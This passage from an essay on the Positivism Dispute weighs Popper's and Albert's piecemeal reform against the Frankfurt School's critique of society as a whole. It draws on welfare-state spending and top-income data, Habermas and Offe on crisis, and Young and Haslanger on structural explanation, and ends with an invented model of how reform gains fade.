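Adorno came close to Popper in rejecting the idea that sociologists who can manage particular situations might extend their control to the whole of society. He wrote that a society managed this way would remain as unfree as before, and that its scientific rulers would merge with powerful cliques even against their will. He also did not want to perfect society as a whole. He used "totality" as a critical term for the way society dominates its members, and he wrote that a liberated humanity would not be a totality. Popper's case against planners with a blueprint therefore does not apply to him.

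Adorno acted in line with this view. In January 1969 students led by Hans-Jürgen Krahl, one of his doctoral students, occupied a room in the Institute for Social Research, and Adorno and his colleagues called the police. Marcuse criticised the decision in letters to Adorno, who died that August before they had settled the disagreement.

### Albert's postscript

Albert answered the introduction in five pages, titled "A Short Surprised Postscript to a Long Introduction". He complained about the size of the book and remarked that even Lenin, who was no professor of philosophy, could tell a positivist from a realist. He also objected that Adorno was attacking opinions his opponents did not hold. Adorno criticised people who wanted certainty, distrusted philosophy or forbade speculation, and Albert pointed out that he and Popper had argued against all three positions.

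He was largely right about this, though he passed over some of Adorno's concessions. Adorno had written that Popper's theory was more flexible than ordinary positivism and, towards the end of Albert's 1964 essay, had found it hard to draw a sharp line between critical rationalism and his own view.

Albert rejected the charge that critical rationalism was neutral towards power, writing that it was by no means the apolitical philosophy Adorno described. He also suggested that a "dialectical contradiction" expressing real conflicts in society could be perfectly compatible with ordinary logic, which would have removed a large obstacle between the two sides. He feared that dialecticians who thought they could do without logic would encourage irrationalism in Germany, whatever they intended.

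### Popper on violence and criticism

Popper replied in *Reason or Revolution?* (1970). He thought nobody had discussed his 27 theses because his opponents "literally did not know how to criticize rationally" what he had said. He answered the charge that his method committed him to the existing order by pointing out that he had brought the same charge against Hegel in 1945, for holding that what is real is reasonable.

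Popper favoured revolution in science and gradual reform in politics, and his explanation began with evolution. Animals and plants evolve by trial and error, and a harmful mutation usually disappears because the organism that carries it dies. Human beings have a language in which to describe things and argue, so they can write a theory down, examine it and reject it, and its author survives. Scientists can therefore propose daring theories.

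Popper concluded that violence would become obsolete if people settled their differences by critical discussion. He called reason "the only alternative to violence so far discovered" and asked intellectuals to serve it by writing simply enough that others could find their mistakes.

He did not explain in this article why violent change prevents people from learning. He referred readers to *The Open Society*, where he had argued that rulers who suppress complaints never hear which of their measures have failed. The two arguments fit together well, because a government that shoots the people who oppose its farm policy has not tested the policy and has lost those most likely to notice a falling harvest.

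This is a strong argument against violence, but not against every sweeping change. In 1989 and 1990 Poland replaced its political system and began to rebuild its economy with very little bloodshed, and its citizens became freer to criticise. Popper could still have objected to attempting so much at once by appealing to his rule of altering one institution at a time, since a government that frees prices and cuts subsidies in the same month cannot easily tell which measure caused the slump that follows.

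The argument also leaves open what people should do when those in power do not listen. A student can show that a professor is wrong without changing the syllabus. Popper relied on elections, law and public opinion to turn criticism into change, but the students doubted that they did so. To answer that doubt, he would have needed evidence about particular institutions.

Popper explained away the students' hostility to society by suggesting that it reflected an unconscious dissatisfaction with their own sterile studies, which had taught them to express trivial ideas in difficult language. He had treated Adorno's pessimism in much the same way at Tübingen. Elsewhere in the article he was more generous, saying he would welcome a contribution from any critic of society, however revolutionary, who wrote clearly and modestly. He allowed that revolutionaries may be more sensitive to social ills than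 others are, and said of revolutions that "the problem is not to do too badly".

### Popper and Marcuse in 1971

On 5 January 1971 Bavarian television broadcast a programme that set Popper against Marcuse. An interviewer questioned each man at his home, and the two, who had met only briefly before, did not debate face to face. Franz Stark edited an expanded text of the programme, *Revolution oder Reform*, published in Munich the same year. According to the publisher's description of the English edition, *Revolution or Reform?* (2020), the two disagreed about human nature, science, philosophy, the practical uses of democracy, and the means needed to achieve social goals.

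Marcuse (1967) had prepared his side of this disagreement in two lectures to students at the Free University of West Berlin in July 1967, a month after the police shooting. One was on the end of utopia and the other on violence and the radical opposition. That year he also raised a difficulty in opposing a society that was making people richer.

Marcuse's (1967) reply to a listener who distrusted humanitarian arguments explains why he thought reforms could not be enough. He said that critics who argue only in terms of technical efficiency will have no reply to the question "What is really so terrible about this system", because it kept increasing wealth, and people who had once lived in misery now had cars, television sets and houses. He thought critics therefore needed ideas that went beyond the system, including humanitarian ones, because the system was not humane.

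In 1937 Horkheimer had expected tensions to grow sharper, whereas Marcuse started from the fact that living standards had risen. The Marxist writer Paul Mattick thought Marcuse differed from those who celebrated this rise only in disliking it. Mattick (1972) wrote that Marcuse found the world in a hopeless state because capitalism had absorbed the workers' revolutionary potential and turned it to its own advantage. On this view, successful reforms were part of the difficulty, since a worker who owns a house has more to lose.

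Popper could have objected that if poverty and prosperity both count against a society, nothing can count in its favour. Marcuse could fairly have replied that people may be comfortable and still have little control over their lives. But he would then have needed to explain how anyone could tell that people lacked such control, and why a series of reforms could not give them more of it.

Marcuse also hoped for more from action than Adorno did. He described students as catalysts who could prepare the way for a revolutionary movement, while Adorno thought conditions ruled out the transformation Marx had expected. But in 1976 Marcuse said he had never considered the movement of the 1960s revolutionary, because only a movement carried by the masses deserves the name.

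The two men also differed over who may take part in criticism. In a 1965 essay on tolerance, Marcuse had argued for withdrawing tolerance from movements of the right. Dutschke likewise wanted no freedom for fascists or for what he called the counter-revolution. Popper also set limits to tolerance, writing in *The Open Society* that a tolerant society may, if necessary, suppress groups that refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer with fists or pistols. Popper's test is how a group behaves towards its opponents, so it can apply to the left as much as to the right. Marcuse's test depends on a judgement about which side is right, and those who make that judgement lose the critics who might have corrected it.

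### Three views of small steps

These writers held three different views of small reforms. The table applies each to the overcrowded seminar, an example none of them used.

| View of small reforms | Who held it | What follows for the seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps are enough | Popper and Albert | Hire lecturers, check the results and correct the next fault |
| Small steps are worth taking but leave the source in place | Adorno | Hire lecturers, and keep asking who decides what students are trained for |
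| Only a break will do | Dutschke, and Marcuse with reservations | Smaller classes may reconcile students to a society they ought to reject |

When Popper called reform "enough," he meant that no ill in a democracy calls for a different method. He did not promise that reform would cure every ill.

Adorno fits the middle row best, because he refused to look down on specific solutions but thought that hunger and the threat of barbarism called for a change in how society is organised. But he did not explain how small steps could lead to that larger change. Horkheimer's 1937 essay is closer to the bottom row, since he wrote that the change he wanted would not come gradually. By 1958, however, he found even Habermas too radical.

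Habermas combined positions that the table separates. In June 1967 he warned publicly that Dutschke's readiness to provoke violence risked a kind of left-wing fascism. At the end of the 1960s he recommended "radical reformism", meaning reforms with clear, publicly debated goals, which people should pursue even if the results did not fit the existing economic system. A reformer who followed this advice could check results as Popper urged while sharing Adorno's suspicion about the source of society's ills.

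University reform soon gave the dispute a practical example. Several West German states gave assistants and students a share of the votes on university bodies, so the reforms went beyond seminar sizes and changed who made decisions. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on a Lower Saxony law, held that professors must keep decisive influence over research and appointments. Popper could have described the ruling as the correction of a mistake. A student who had read Adorno might have answered that the reform met resistance as soon as it affected the distribution of power.

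## The welfare state as a test of both positions

The welfare state offers a much longer record of small reforms than West German university reform, which was too recent and too local to show whether small steps can change a whole society. From the 1880s onwards, governments in the richer countries introduced pensions, health insurance, unemployment pay and progressive taxes, mostly one law at a time and increasingly under elected parliaments. Marx had traced poverty, unemployment and the concentration of wealth to capitalism as a whole. Popper's case for piecemeal reform has strong support if these laws cured those ills, while the Frankfurt School's suspicion of it has some support if the ills returned or took another form.

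### Popper's claim that Marx's capitalism had gone

Popper thought the matter was largely settled by 1945. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2* (1945), he accepted Marx's picture of the economy of his own time as "only too true" and agreed that wealth tends to concentrate where nobody restrains it. But he rejected Marx's conclusion that no reform could make the workers better off.

Marx argued that each employer has to accumulate capital and install machines or lose business to rivals who do. The machines put people out of work, and the unemployed compete for jobs, which holds down everyone else's wages. Misery therefore grows along with wealth, and no single employer can prevent it, because an employer who paid more out of kindness would go under.

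Popper answered that this holds only if nobody intervenes from outside the market. A law that shortens the working day binds every competitor, so an employer who treats workers well is no longer at a disadvantage. Heavy taxes on incomes and inheritances work against concentration. Popper also noted that one reform can lead to another, because a state that pays unemployment insurance has a reason to experiment with preventing slumps. He thought Sweden had already shown what governments could do to prevent them. Marx, he wrote, had never investigated such measures and so could not have proved them useless.

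Popper concluded that "unrestrained capitalism is gone" and that democratic intervention had replaced it. He found that the democracies had carried out, wholly or in part, most of the ten measures that Marx and Engels had demanded in the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, which included a progressive income tax, free schooling and an end to child labour in factories. Shearmur (2008) describes the politics behind this as a radical humanitarianism, which Popper came to embrace as he gradually gave up his early socialism.

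Free-market critics deny that such a system can last. An article from the Mises Institute rejects Popper's view that intervention is a third option besides the free market and central planning. The economist Ludwig von Mises had argued that each intervention causes new problems that lead to another, until the state controls everything. Popper shared some of this worry. In chapter 17 he distinguished laws that set a fixed framework, such as a limit on working hours, from powers that let officials act as they see fit. He preferred the first kind wherever possible, because citizens can know the rules in advance and parliament can correct them after discussion.

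The claim was bold for 1945. About a quarter of American workers had been unemployed in 1933, and full employment had returned only with the war. Popper said only that progress depended on what people did, not that it would continue. The evidence for his claim was stronger in the next thirty years than in the previous thirty.

### Spending and top incomes since 1910

The table gives rounded figures for three countries. Social spending means public money for pensions, health care, unemployment and family benefits, but not schools. The spending figures for 1910 follow the economic historian Peter Lindert, and the later ones broadly follow the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The income shares come from tax records of the kind the World Inequality Database compiles, the earliest of which date from the decade after 1910.

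| Country | Social spending, % of GDP: about 1910 | Mid-1970s | Early 2020s | Income share of the top 1%, before tax: 1910s | Mid-1970s | Early 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | under 1 | 13 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 20 |
| Britain | 1 | 15 | 21 | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| France | under 1 | 20 | 31 | 20 | 9 | 12 |

A follower of Popper would point out that the richest 1% of the population lost about half or more of its share over six decades in which elected governments built up the welfare state. Under Marx's law, as Popper stated it, this should not have happened.

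A critic would point out that social spending went on rising after the 1970s, yet the top share of income recovered completely in the United States and regained about half of what it had lost in Britain. Welfare payments evidently did not keep incomes from concentrating again. A follower of Popper could reply that the recovery was much smaller in France, which was part of the same world economy, so national laws and institutions still made a difference. The American government cut its top rate of income tax from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988, and a later government can reverse such a change.

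That reply is fair, but it raises a problem for Popper, whose method depends on people correcting what has gone wrong. In the United States the top share has been high for decades without correction, either because voters do not regard it as an evil or because those who do lack the power to change it.

The figures measure income before taxes and benefits, so they leave out most of what the welfare state does for people at the bottom, and the last column is not a measure of poverty. Some economists who count untaxed income differently find a much smaller rise in the United States.

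### How a slump becomes a deficit

In *Legitimation Crisis* (1976, German original 1973), Habermas conceded a good deal to Popper. He wrote that since the war the most advanced capitalist countries had kept class conflict out of the open and had turned periodic slumps into lasting inflation with milder ups and downs. He also criticised the orthodox Marxists who treated every act of the state as a product of economic laws, objecting, as Albert could have, that their approach "deprives the economic theory of crisis of a possible empirical test".

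But Habermas suspected that the crisis had moved rather than ended. In his account, large firms and strong unions settle wages between them, and the firms pass the cost on in their prices. Workers without a strong union pay through inflation. Meanwhile the state covers costs that private firms do not, including roads, research, training, health care, unemployment relief and the repair of environmental damage. It has to finance all of this through taxes, and it must raise and spend the money in a way that keeps the economy growing and seems acceptable to the public.

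An invented budget shows how the two demands conflict. A government takes in and spends 100 billion a year. A slump cuts its revenue to 92 billion and raises its spending to 106 billion, mostly through unemployment pay. To close the gap of 14 billion, it could tax profits more heavily, but firms might then invest less. It could cut benefits, but people have planned their lives around them. It could borrow, but it would then have to spend part of next year's budget on interest. A slump in 1890 would have closed factories and left families hungry. This one also closes factories, but benefits keep the families fed, and much of the conflict is now about the budget.

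Habermas called it a rationality crisis when officials fail to make enough consistent decisions to steer the economy, and a legitimation crisis when the government loses the public loyalty it needs.

The loss of loyalty follows from the government's promises. When the market seemed to work by itself, people could regard losing a job as a misfortune, like a bad harvest. Once a government has promised to prevent slumps, an economic crisis loses what Habermas called "the mantle of a natural fate", and people hold the government responsible. The government then loses support just when it needs the most freedom to act.

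Habermas added a non-financial reason, that government planning reaches into matters people used to take for granted. In his example, officials had once merely written down what schools traditionally taught. When they begin to plan the curriculum, they show that children could be learning something else, and parents start to ask for reasons. He thought no administration could produce new traditions to replace the old ones, so people look for compensation in money, leisure and security. A legitimation crisis begins when these demands grow faster than the economy can meet them, or when people want something that such rewards cannot provide.

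### What Habermas objected to in small steps

*Legitimation Crisis* also discusses step-by-step planning, in a passage closer to the issue of reform than anything Habermas wrote against Albert in the 1960s. He did not treat every policy of modest, middle-range steps as a sign of failure, but he objected that officials seek a compromise among organised interests without first letting the public discuss which interests everyone could share. He borrowed the phrase "democratic incrementalism" for planning that begins with such discussion, and held that advanced capitalism excludes it because private firms make investment decisions for profit.

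So by 1973 Habermas was objecting to how people choose the steps, and much less to their size. A reformer could accept this and still doubt that capitalism rules out a better way of choosing them. Many countries have held public inquiries, referendums and long parliamentary debates over pensions or health care. These discussions may have been imperfect, but Habermas would have had to show that private investment made them so.

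He openly acknowledged that he had established little. He wrote that the available indicators were inadequate, that he could not decide whether capitalism might transform itself, and that capitalism might permanently avoid economic crisis. He also allowed that the public might not demand more than the system could supply, and thought post-war history suggested this.

This caution was honest, but it made the theory hard to refute. Habermas claimed that an advanced capitalist society, unless it has overcome its susceptibility to crisis altogether, is in danger from at least one of four crises, in the economy, in administration, in public loyalty or in people's motivation to work and take part. A calm society would therefore not count against him. He also admitted that some of these failures are difficult to recognise. A firm's bankruptcy is obvious, but a hospital service may get worse gradually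 while patients adjust to it. Still, he told researchers where to look, which Horkheimer and Adorno had hardly done.

### Offe's contradiction

Claus Offe, a sociologist whose research Habermas used, described the mechanism more precisely. In *Contradictions of the Welfare State*, Offe (1984) argued that the state's tax income depends on private investment, which a government cannot order, so it has to keep conditions attractive to firms. Yet an industrial economy needs things that markets do not reliably provide, such as mass schooling, affordable housing and health services. The state must supply these outside the market so that the market can work.

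The welfare state changes the balance between employers and workers. Unemployment pay, for example, allows people to live for a time without selling their labour, so they can refuse bad jobs. Offe called this effect decommodification. Employers then find labour more expensive and less compliant, and some invest less or move abroad. Offe observed that it hardly matters whether they exaggerate the burden, because if investors believe it is intolerable and stop investing, output and tax revenue fall and the burden becomes intolerable in practice.

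Offe therefore agreed with much of what conservatives said against the welfare state. He thought they were wrong to suppose that society could do without it, because its sudden disappearance would bring conflict and anarchy. He wrote that "while capitalism cannot coexist with, neither can it exist without, the welfare state".

Offe also set out the left's criticism that most redistribution takes place among wage earners, for instance from the healthy to the sick, and hardly affects the division between labour and capital. That would help explain how social spending and top incomes could rise together after 1980. Socialist critics added that the state pays to deal with the consequences of social ills but leaves their causes alone. For example, it treats diseases that people contract at work instead of preventing them, because prevention would mean interfering with management. This criticism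 goes too far, since factory laws did interfere with management by limiting working hours and regulating dangerous machines, and Offe himself counted labour protection among the welfare state's achievements.

Offe himself raised the possibility that some level of welfare would preserve order without discouraging investment. If that level exists and governments are sensible enough to find it, he had identified a difficult but manageable balance rather than a contradiction. He considered both conditions highly uncertain. Later results were better than he expected, at least in northern Europe. Denmark and Sweden have spent around a quarter of their national income on social purposes for decades and remain among the richest countries in the world. Offe had allowed for something like this, since he thought that countries with strong social democratic parties might settle the right level of welfare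 in talks between unions, employers and the state, though at the expense of badly organised workers.

### After 1975

Events in the 1970s at first seemed to support both men's positions. Inflation rose, budgets fell into deficit, and in 1976 the British government had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund and cut its spending plans. In the United States, the share of people who said they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from about three-quarters in 1964 to about a third in 1974. The Vietnam War and Watergate probably caused more of that decline than the welfare budget did.

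Voters then changed governments but kept their constitutions, and the new governments promised less. Habermas had considered that a state might refuse responsibility for the victims of economic change, but he thought this would not work for long, because the state would have to plan more to keep growth going and people would again hold it to account. Margaret Thatcher's government refused such responsibility more openly than any British government since the war, and won the 1983 election with about three million people out of work. It evidently persuaded enough voters that unemployment was once more a matter for the market. Its victory is the clearest evidence against the idea that losing public loyalty firmly limits what a government can do.

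Offe had thought that abolishing the welfare state would require abolishing political democracy and the unions, and that leaders such as Thatcher could make only marginal changes. He was right about spending, which did not fall back. But British unions had about 13 million members in 1979 and have about half as many today. This decline fits a distinction Offe drew between the politics of laws and budgets and a deeper struggle over how much power each group has. He asked whether the welfare state could change that distribution of power or would remain confined by it. In Britain and America, employers and investors gained power after 1980 while the welfare programmes survived, so a reformer who watched only the programmes would have missed this shift.

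Offe thought the welfare state had been crucial to democracy, not a mistake. He explains why in Razmadze's (2018) interview with him, *Democracy Can't Survive Without the Welfare State*, which also covers the instability of even the strongest economies.

### Habermas's turn to constitutional democracy

Gilbert (2019) describes in *The Crisis Paradigm* how Habermas himself largely abandoned his theory of a single crisis that develops without people's awareness and shows itself in symptoms. In his later view, there were several crises, and they depended on people recognising them and arguing about them in public.

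In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas divided society into two parts. Markets and state administration form the system, which coordinates people through money and power without their having to agree. The family, friendship, schooling and public discussion belong to the lifeworld, where people coordinate by reaching an understanding. Habermas no longer wanted to replace markets and bureaucracies, because he thought a complex society could not do without them. He objected to money and power taking over activities that depend on understanding, which he called the colonisation of the lifeworld.

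Habermas thought that even successful welfare law could give freedom and take it away at the same time. A legal right to support frees an old widow from charity. But an office must first fit her life to its rules, and it then responds to loneliness or illness with a payment or a prescribed treatment. Popper had hoped that clear general rules would protect citizens from the discretion of officials, but here the rules themselves cause some of the harm, so clearer ones may not help.

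*Between Facts and Norms* (1992) turned to who makes the law. Habermas held that a legal norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. Citizens' groups and the press identify problems, public debate draws attention to them, and elections and parliaments turn the result into laws that bind the administration. One of his examples was special protection for working mothers. Lawmakers intended it to help women, but it could make employers less willing to hire them. He concluded that women themselves must help decide which differences between the sexes the law should recognise.

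Habermas now relied on elections, constitutional rights, free criticism and laws that parliaments can amend, which were most of the political means Popper had asked for. The example of the working mothers also involves a reform with an unwanted side effect that people discover and correct. Habermas no longer justified practical aims by appealing to the course of history, the main target of Albert's charge that totality served as a "fetish".

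Habermas did not concede everything. Popper's main requirement for a democracy was that people can remove their rulers without bloodshed. Habermas thought this was not enough, because people may change their government regularly and still have no part in deciding what it does. He also continued to argue that wealth and administrative power distort public debate. But even where he did change his mind, that does not prove Popper's side right. Habermas tied crises to what people recognise, which gave citizens the chance to contest a diagnosis, but he had less to say about harms that nobody has yet noticed, which had worried Adorno.

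### Wars, growth and the fear of revolution

Neither side can cite the long fall in inequality as evidence for its theory without accounting for the two world wars, which destroyed fortunes and accustomed people to taxes that no parliament would have passed in peacetime. The top rate of American income tax was 7 per cent in 1913 and 94 per cent in 1944. Offe noted that war and its aftermath often speeded up welfare legislation dramatically, and that governments regularly kept the measures they had introduced.

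Sweden is a rough check because it stayed out of both wars. The share held by its richest 1 per cent also fell by well over half between the 1910s and the 1970s, so fighting a war was not necessary for such a fall. But Sweden, like its neighbours, had fast economic growth. Output per person in western Europe rose by about 4 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, which let governments pay for new benefits while nearly everyone's income went up. Growth has been much slower since. Fast growth may have made the reforms affordable, and the reforms may have helped growth by keeping up demand and educating workers. It is hard to separate the effects of growth and reform by comparing countries that all had both.

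The reforms also came too quickly to satisfy Popper's rule of changing one thing at a time. Between 1946 and 1948 Britain set up national insurance and the National Health Service (NHS) and nationalised its coal mines and railways. Some of these measures can be judged separately, for example by counting how many people saw a doctor before and after the NHS began. But that method can't show how much each measure contributed to the fall in inequality.

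The fear of revolution is the hardest influence to weigh. Bismarck outlawed socialist organisations in Germany in 1878 and began compulsory social insurance in 1883, and Offe called such measures pre-emptive strikes against the workers' movement. If governments made reforms they would have refused without that fear, revolutionaries deserve part of the credit for gradual reform. Popper, by contrast, argued that when a large party leaves it unclear whether it will use violence, it frightens its opponents into attacking democracy, and he thought Marxist parties had helped fascism in this way. German history fits both accounts, since Germany had the first national insurance schemes and, fifty years later, the Nazi dictatorship.

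## Putting the claim about the whole into testable form

Germany's historical record fits both accounts, so it cannot show which is right. We can learn more from such records only if we state the Frankfurt School's claim so that evidence could count against it. In its simplest form, the claim is that the structure of a society produces an ill, so small reforms fail to cure it. This combines a statement about causes with a prediction about reforms, and the participants in the dispute rarely tested either on an actual case.

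### Later judgements of the dispute

Most later readers thought that the two sides had talked past each other. In his introduction to the volume by Adorno and colleagues, Frisby considered two explanations. One was confusion over terms, since everyone involved complained of being misunderstood. The other was that the theories were incommensurable, Feyerabend's word for theories that no common standard can compare. Frisby added that people can usually argue about a method only if they agree on what they are studying. In this dispute, some participants did not accept that what others regarded as the real object of social research was a genuine object. He also found it ironic that the critics of existing research methods did not develop their own.

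In 1990 Robert D'Amico called the dispute a "misfire". According to Szrot, he thought its real subject was the tension between utopianism and fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs may be mistaken. D'Amico also warned against merging the explanation of society with the moral commitment to fight oppression, because explanation requires a readiness to adapt to the data, which such a commitment rules out. The warning matters for testing the Frankfurt claim because someone determined to abolish private landlords, for example, has a motive for finding that rent subsidies fail.

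Tello-Navarro and Valenzuela-Cáceres (2024) report in *Análisis de “La disputa del positivismo en la sociología alemana”* that some scholars consider the controversy false because no positivist took part in it. Others consider it sterile because the participants were too entrenched in their political positions to discuss each other's ideas.

*The Critique of Social Reason in the Popper-Adorno Debate* argues that Popper and Adorno had a real disagreement at Tübingen, against the common view that the exchange was a missed encounter. On its account, Popper treated criticism as the work of one part of society, the community of researchers, while Adorno wanted to criticise all of society, including how researchers reason. The article's view that nobody could refute a hypothesis about capitalism overlooks Albert's point that people test statements, not concepts.

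An older dispute gives a better clue to how a test might work. In *Positivism–Polemics–Politics*, Sandner (2025) describes how Horkheimer attacked the Vienna Circle in 1937, partly on political grounds, and then refused to print a reply by one of its members, Otto Neurath. Horkheimer had told a story about opponents of animal experiments who visited a laboratory where the staff had cut the animals' vocal cords. The visitors heard no cries and so left reassured. Horkheimer thought this showed how easily people who trust observation can be deceived. Neurath asked why an empiricist trained in biology should have more trouble discovering the surgery than a critic trained in dialectics.

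Both men had a point. The visitors would never have discovered the suffering by listening, so they needed a suspicion about what lay behind the silence. But once someone had that suspicion, examining the animals' throats could confirm or refute it. A claim about the structure of society can be tested in the same way if the person who makes it says where to look for evidence.

### Sandy and the shortage of flats

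Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, gave an account of structure that does not depend on Hegel's logic. She set it out in essays, lectures and *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011. Her main example in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) is Sandy, a single mother of two whose building a developer has bought to turn into condominiums.

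Sandy is a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses. She looks for a flat nearer to work, but most of the homes there are single-family houses. The flats she can afford are either far away or in areas she thinks are unsafe for her children. The wait for a housing subsidy is two years. She spends her savings on the deposit for a car and finds a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from the mall. The landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, as landlords there typically do, and she faces homelessness because she cannot pay it.

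Nobody in this story cheats Sandy or breaks the law, and the letting agent goes out of his way to help her. Young still calls her situation unjust because its causes are social. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) gives a further reason: Sandy lives in an affluent society where other people benefit from the practices that led to her predicament.

Young uses "structure" to mean the social positions people occupy and the relations between them, which give some people more options than others. People keep these relations going by following ordinary rules and expectations. Their past actions also leave physical traces, such as roads and railway lines, which limit what others can do later. Young avoided the word "system" because it suggests a more closely bounded unity than she found in society. Her account therefore requires much less than Adorno's totality, since she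 claims only that many actions combine to produce a shortage that none of the actors intended, not that every social fact depends on the whole.

Young also predicted that a city will have too little decent, affordable housing if its capitalist economy is generally healthy and it lacks large-scale non-profit investment in housing. A researcher could look for prosperous cities without such investment where people like Sandy find homes easily, and several of them would be strong evidence against her prediction. The prediction also implies that such investment is a remedy. Vienna began to build municipal housing on a large scale in 1923, and about half of its residents now live in homes owned by the city or by limited-profit associations. Newcomers without a claim to one of these homes still face the private market, but the city government was evidently able to change much of the structure.

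Young held that in most cases nobody can trace which person's actions produced which part of a structural harm, and concluded that the ordinary idea of liability does not fit such harms. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review essay on her book, answers that her idea of causation was too narrow. Suppose Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join. Each woman is liable, even though the other's fire alone would have destroyed the house. The essay also objects that Young never analysed what it means to "contribute" to an injustice.

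A defender of Young could accept the point about liability. Even if a court made every landlord and developer pay Sandy compensation, the next single mother would look for a flat in the same market. The complaint about the word "contribute" is more serious for anyone who wants a test. One solution is to apply the word to rules, so that a rule contributes to the shortage if changing it would change the number of people who cannot find a home.

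As the example of the fires shows, testing each change separately may not be enough. If planning rules keep flats scarce and the demand for three months' rent excludes people without savings, either barrier alone may leave Sandy homeless, so a city would also have to test the two changes together.

### Haslanger on the question an explanation answers

In her 2016 article "What Is a (Social) Structural Explanation?", the MIT philosopher Sally Haslanger treats a structure as a whole in which each part's relations to the others limit what it can do. A structural explanation shows how a person's place in such a whole limited the outcome.

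Haslanger uses an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher of 50 students decides in advance to give only one A. Mary writes the best paper and gets it. The quality of her paper explains why she got the A rather than another student, but it does not explain why 49 students went without one. Even if every student had worked twice as hard, 49 would still have gone without.

Another of her examples is a couple, Lisa and Larry, who have a child and cannot find affordable childcare. Because men tend to earn more than women, the family loses less money if Lisa gives up her job, so she does. This is a sensible choice for the couple, but it leaves Lisa with less income of her own, and when many couples do the same, employers have a reason to expect women to quit.

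The usual objection comes from methodological individualists, who hold that a complete explanation of social events refers only to individuals and their circumstances. They would say that Lisa and every other woman in her position had reasons, and that once we know those reasons, nothing remains to explain. On this view, "structure" is only shorthand for a long list of choices. Popper was a moderate individualist, since he allowed institutions into the description of a person's situation.

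Haslanger replies that the two explanations answer different questions. Lisa's reasons explain why she left her job, but not why the woman is usually the one who leaves across thousands of couples with different characters and opinions. A researcher can test the structural explanation by checking whether this pattern persists when different people hold the same positions. The positions explain the pattern if it persists, but not if it disappears when, for example, more ambitious women enter the same jobs.

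This clarifies the first half of the Frankfurt claim but doesn't support the second half. The teacher could end the shortage of As with a single announcement. Cheap public childcare might change what thousands of couples decide, and a government can introduce it by an ordinary law. So a small reform may cure an ill that has a structural cause. Someone who expects reforms to fail has to explain why their effects will not last. Young suggested one reason when she wrote that rules, buildings and habits reinforce each other, which makes the relations between positions hard to change.

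### How long a gain lasts

The following example and its figures are invented. In one city, 40 per cent of low-paid workers can rent a decent flat within 45 minutes of their jobs. The city introduces a permanent rent subsidy, and the share rises to 50 per cent, a gain of 10 points. Landlords then notice that tenants can pay more and begin to raise rents, so a fraction *r* of the remaining gain disappears each year.

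If *r* is 0.5, half of the remaining gain fades every year, so the 10 points shrink to about 0.6 after four years. If *r* is 0.05, about 8.1 points are left after four years. The subsidy and its first-year gain are the same in both cases.

The city may also keep improving the scheme and add *s* points every year. The gain in any year is then what survived from the year before plus the new points:

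gain this year = (1 − *r*) × gain last year + *s*

The gain levels off at *s*/*r*, where the amount the city adds each year, *s*, equals the amount that fades, *r* times the gain. If the city adds 2 points a year, it ends with a gain of 4 points when *r* is 0.5 and 40 points when *r* is 0.05. Reaching nine-tenths of the 40-point gain would take about 45 years.

Conditions may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the subsidy, for instance because developers convert flats into condominiums. If this lowers the level by *d* points a year, the level settles at (*s* − *d*)/*r*. With 2 points of improvement and 3 points of worsening a year, and *r* at 0.05, it settles at −20, which means only 20 per cent of workers can find a suitable flat.

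| Case | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One gain of 10 points, after four years | 0.6 | 8.1 |
| 2 points added every year, final level | 4 | 40 |
| 2 points added and 3 lost every year, final level | −2 | −20 |

The Frankfurt School's pessimism about reform amounts to expecting a high *r*. Adorno's remark that organisations must take on the forms of the society around them is one reason to expect gains to fade. Popper's side expects *r* to be low, or thinks reformers can lower it. For example, the city might limit rent increases for tenants who receive the subsidy. If this cut *r* from 0.5 to 0.05, the same 2 points a year would lead to a gain of 40 points instead of 4. Without the limit, the city would have to add 20 points a year to reach 40.

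Horkheimer's 1937 expectation that tensions would grow ever sharper is closer to a claim about *d*. The −20 in the table is a case in which a society declines even though each reform works and its effects last, because the reforms are too small. A follower of Popper would advise the city to do more, while a critic would ask what prevents it from doing so.

### What would count against each side

To estimate *r*, a researcher needs to compare the reformed city with a similar city that has no subsidy. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and conditions worsen by 3 points a year. In the first year after the reform, the share falls from 50 to 42 per cent in the reformed city and from 40 to 37 per cent in the other. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 5, so half of the gain has faded. An observer who watched only the reformed city might conclude that 8 of the 10 points had faded, but 3 of those 8 come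 from the general worsening, which affects both cities equally.

With such a comparison, a critic of small reforms can make a forecast that may turn out wrong. Before the subsidy begins, the critic would have to say how much of the gain will be left after four years and what will remove the rest. If the critic expects the harm to return in another form, such as longer journeys to work, the forecast must name that form. If 8 of the 10 points remain and journeys to work have not become longer, the critic was wrong about this reform. One case would not refute a general claim about capitalist societies, but a series of lasting gains in housing, health and wages would make that claim hard to defend.

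Reformers should also make a forecast, because Albert set no limit on the number of repairs. The city could decide in advance that if half of each gain still fades every year after three attempts to slow the loss, it will stop adjusting subsidies and consider a larger change, such as building homes itself. Three is arbitrary, but any limit announced beforehand is better than none because it keeps officials from treating every failure as a reason for one more adjustment.

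### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *r* as constant, but it may change. It falls if a reform creates its own defenders, such as tenants who vote to keep a subsidy that has benefited them, and rises if a reform threatens powerful people and they organise against it. Gains can also survive for decades and then shrink after a change of government, as the fall in American top incomes did. A four-year comparison would miss the later loss.

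The formula also applies the same *r* to losses as to gains. When *r* is 0.5, half of the damage is therefore undone each year, which is why the final level in the table is only −2. A critic could reasonably object that the market quickly erodes tenants' gains but does not restore their losses. The formula would then need two rates, and researchers would have to measure both.

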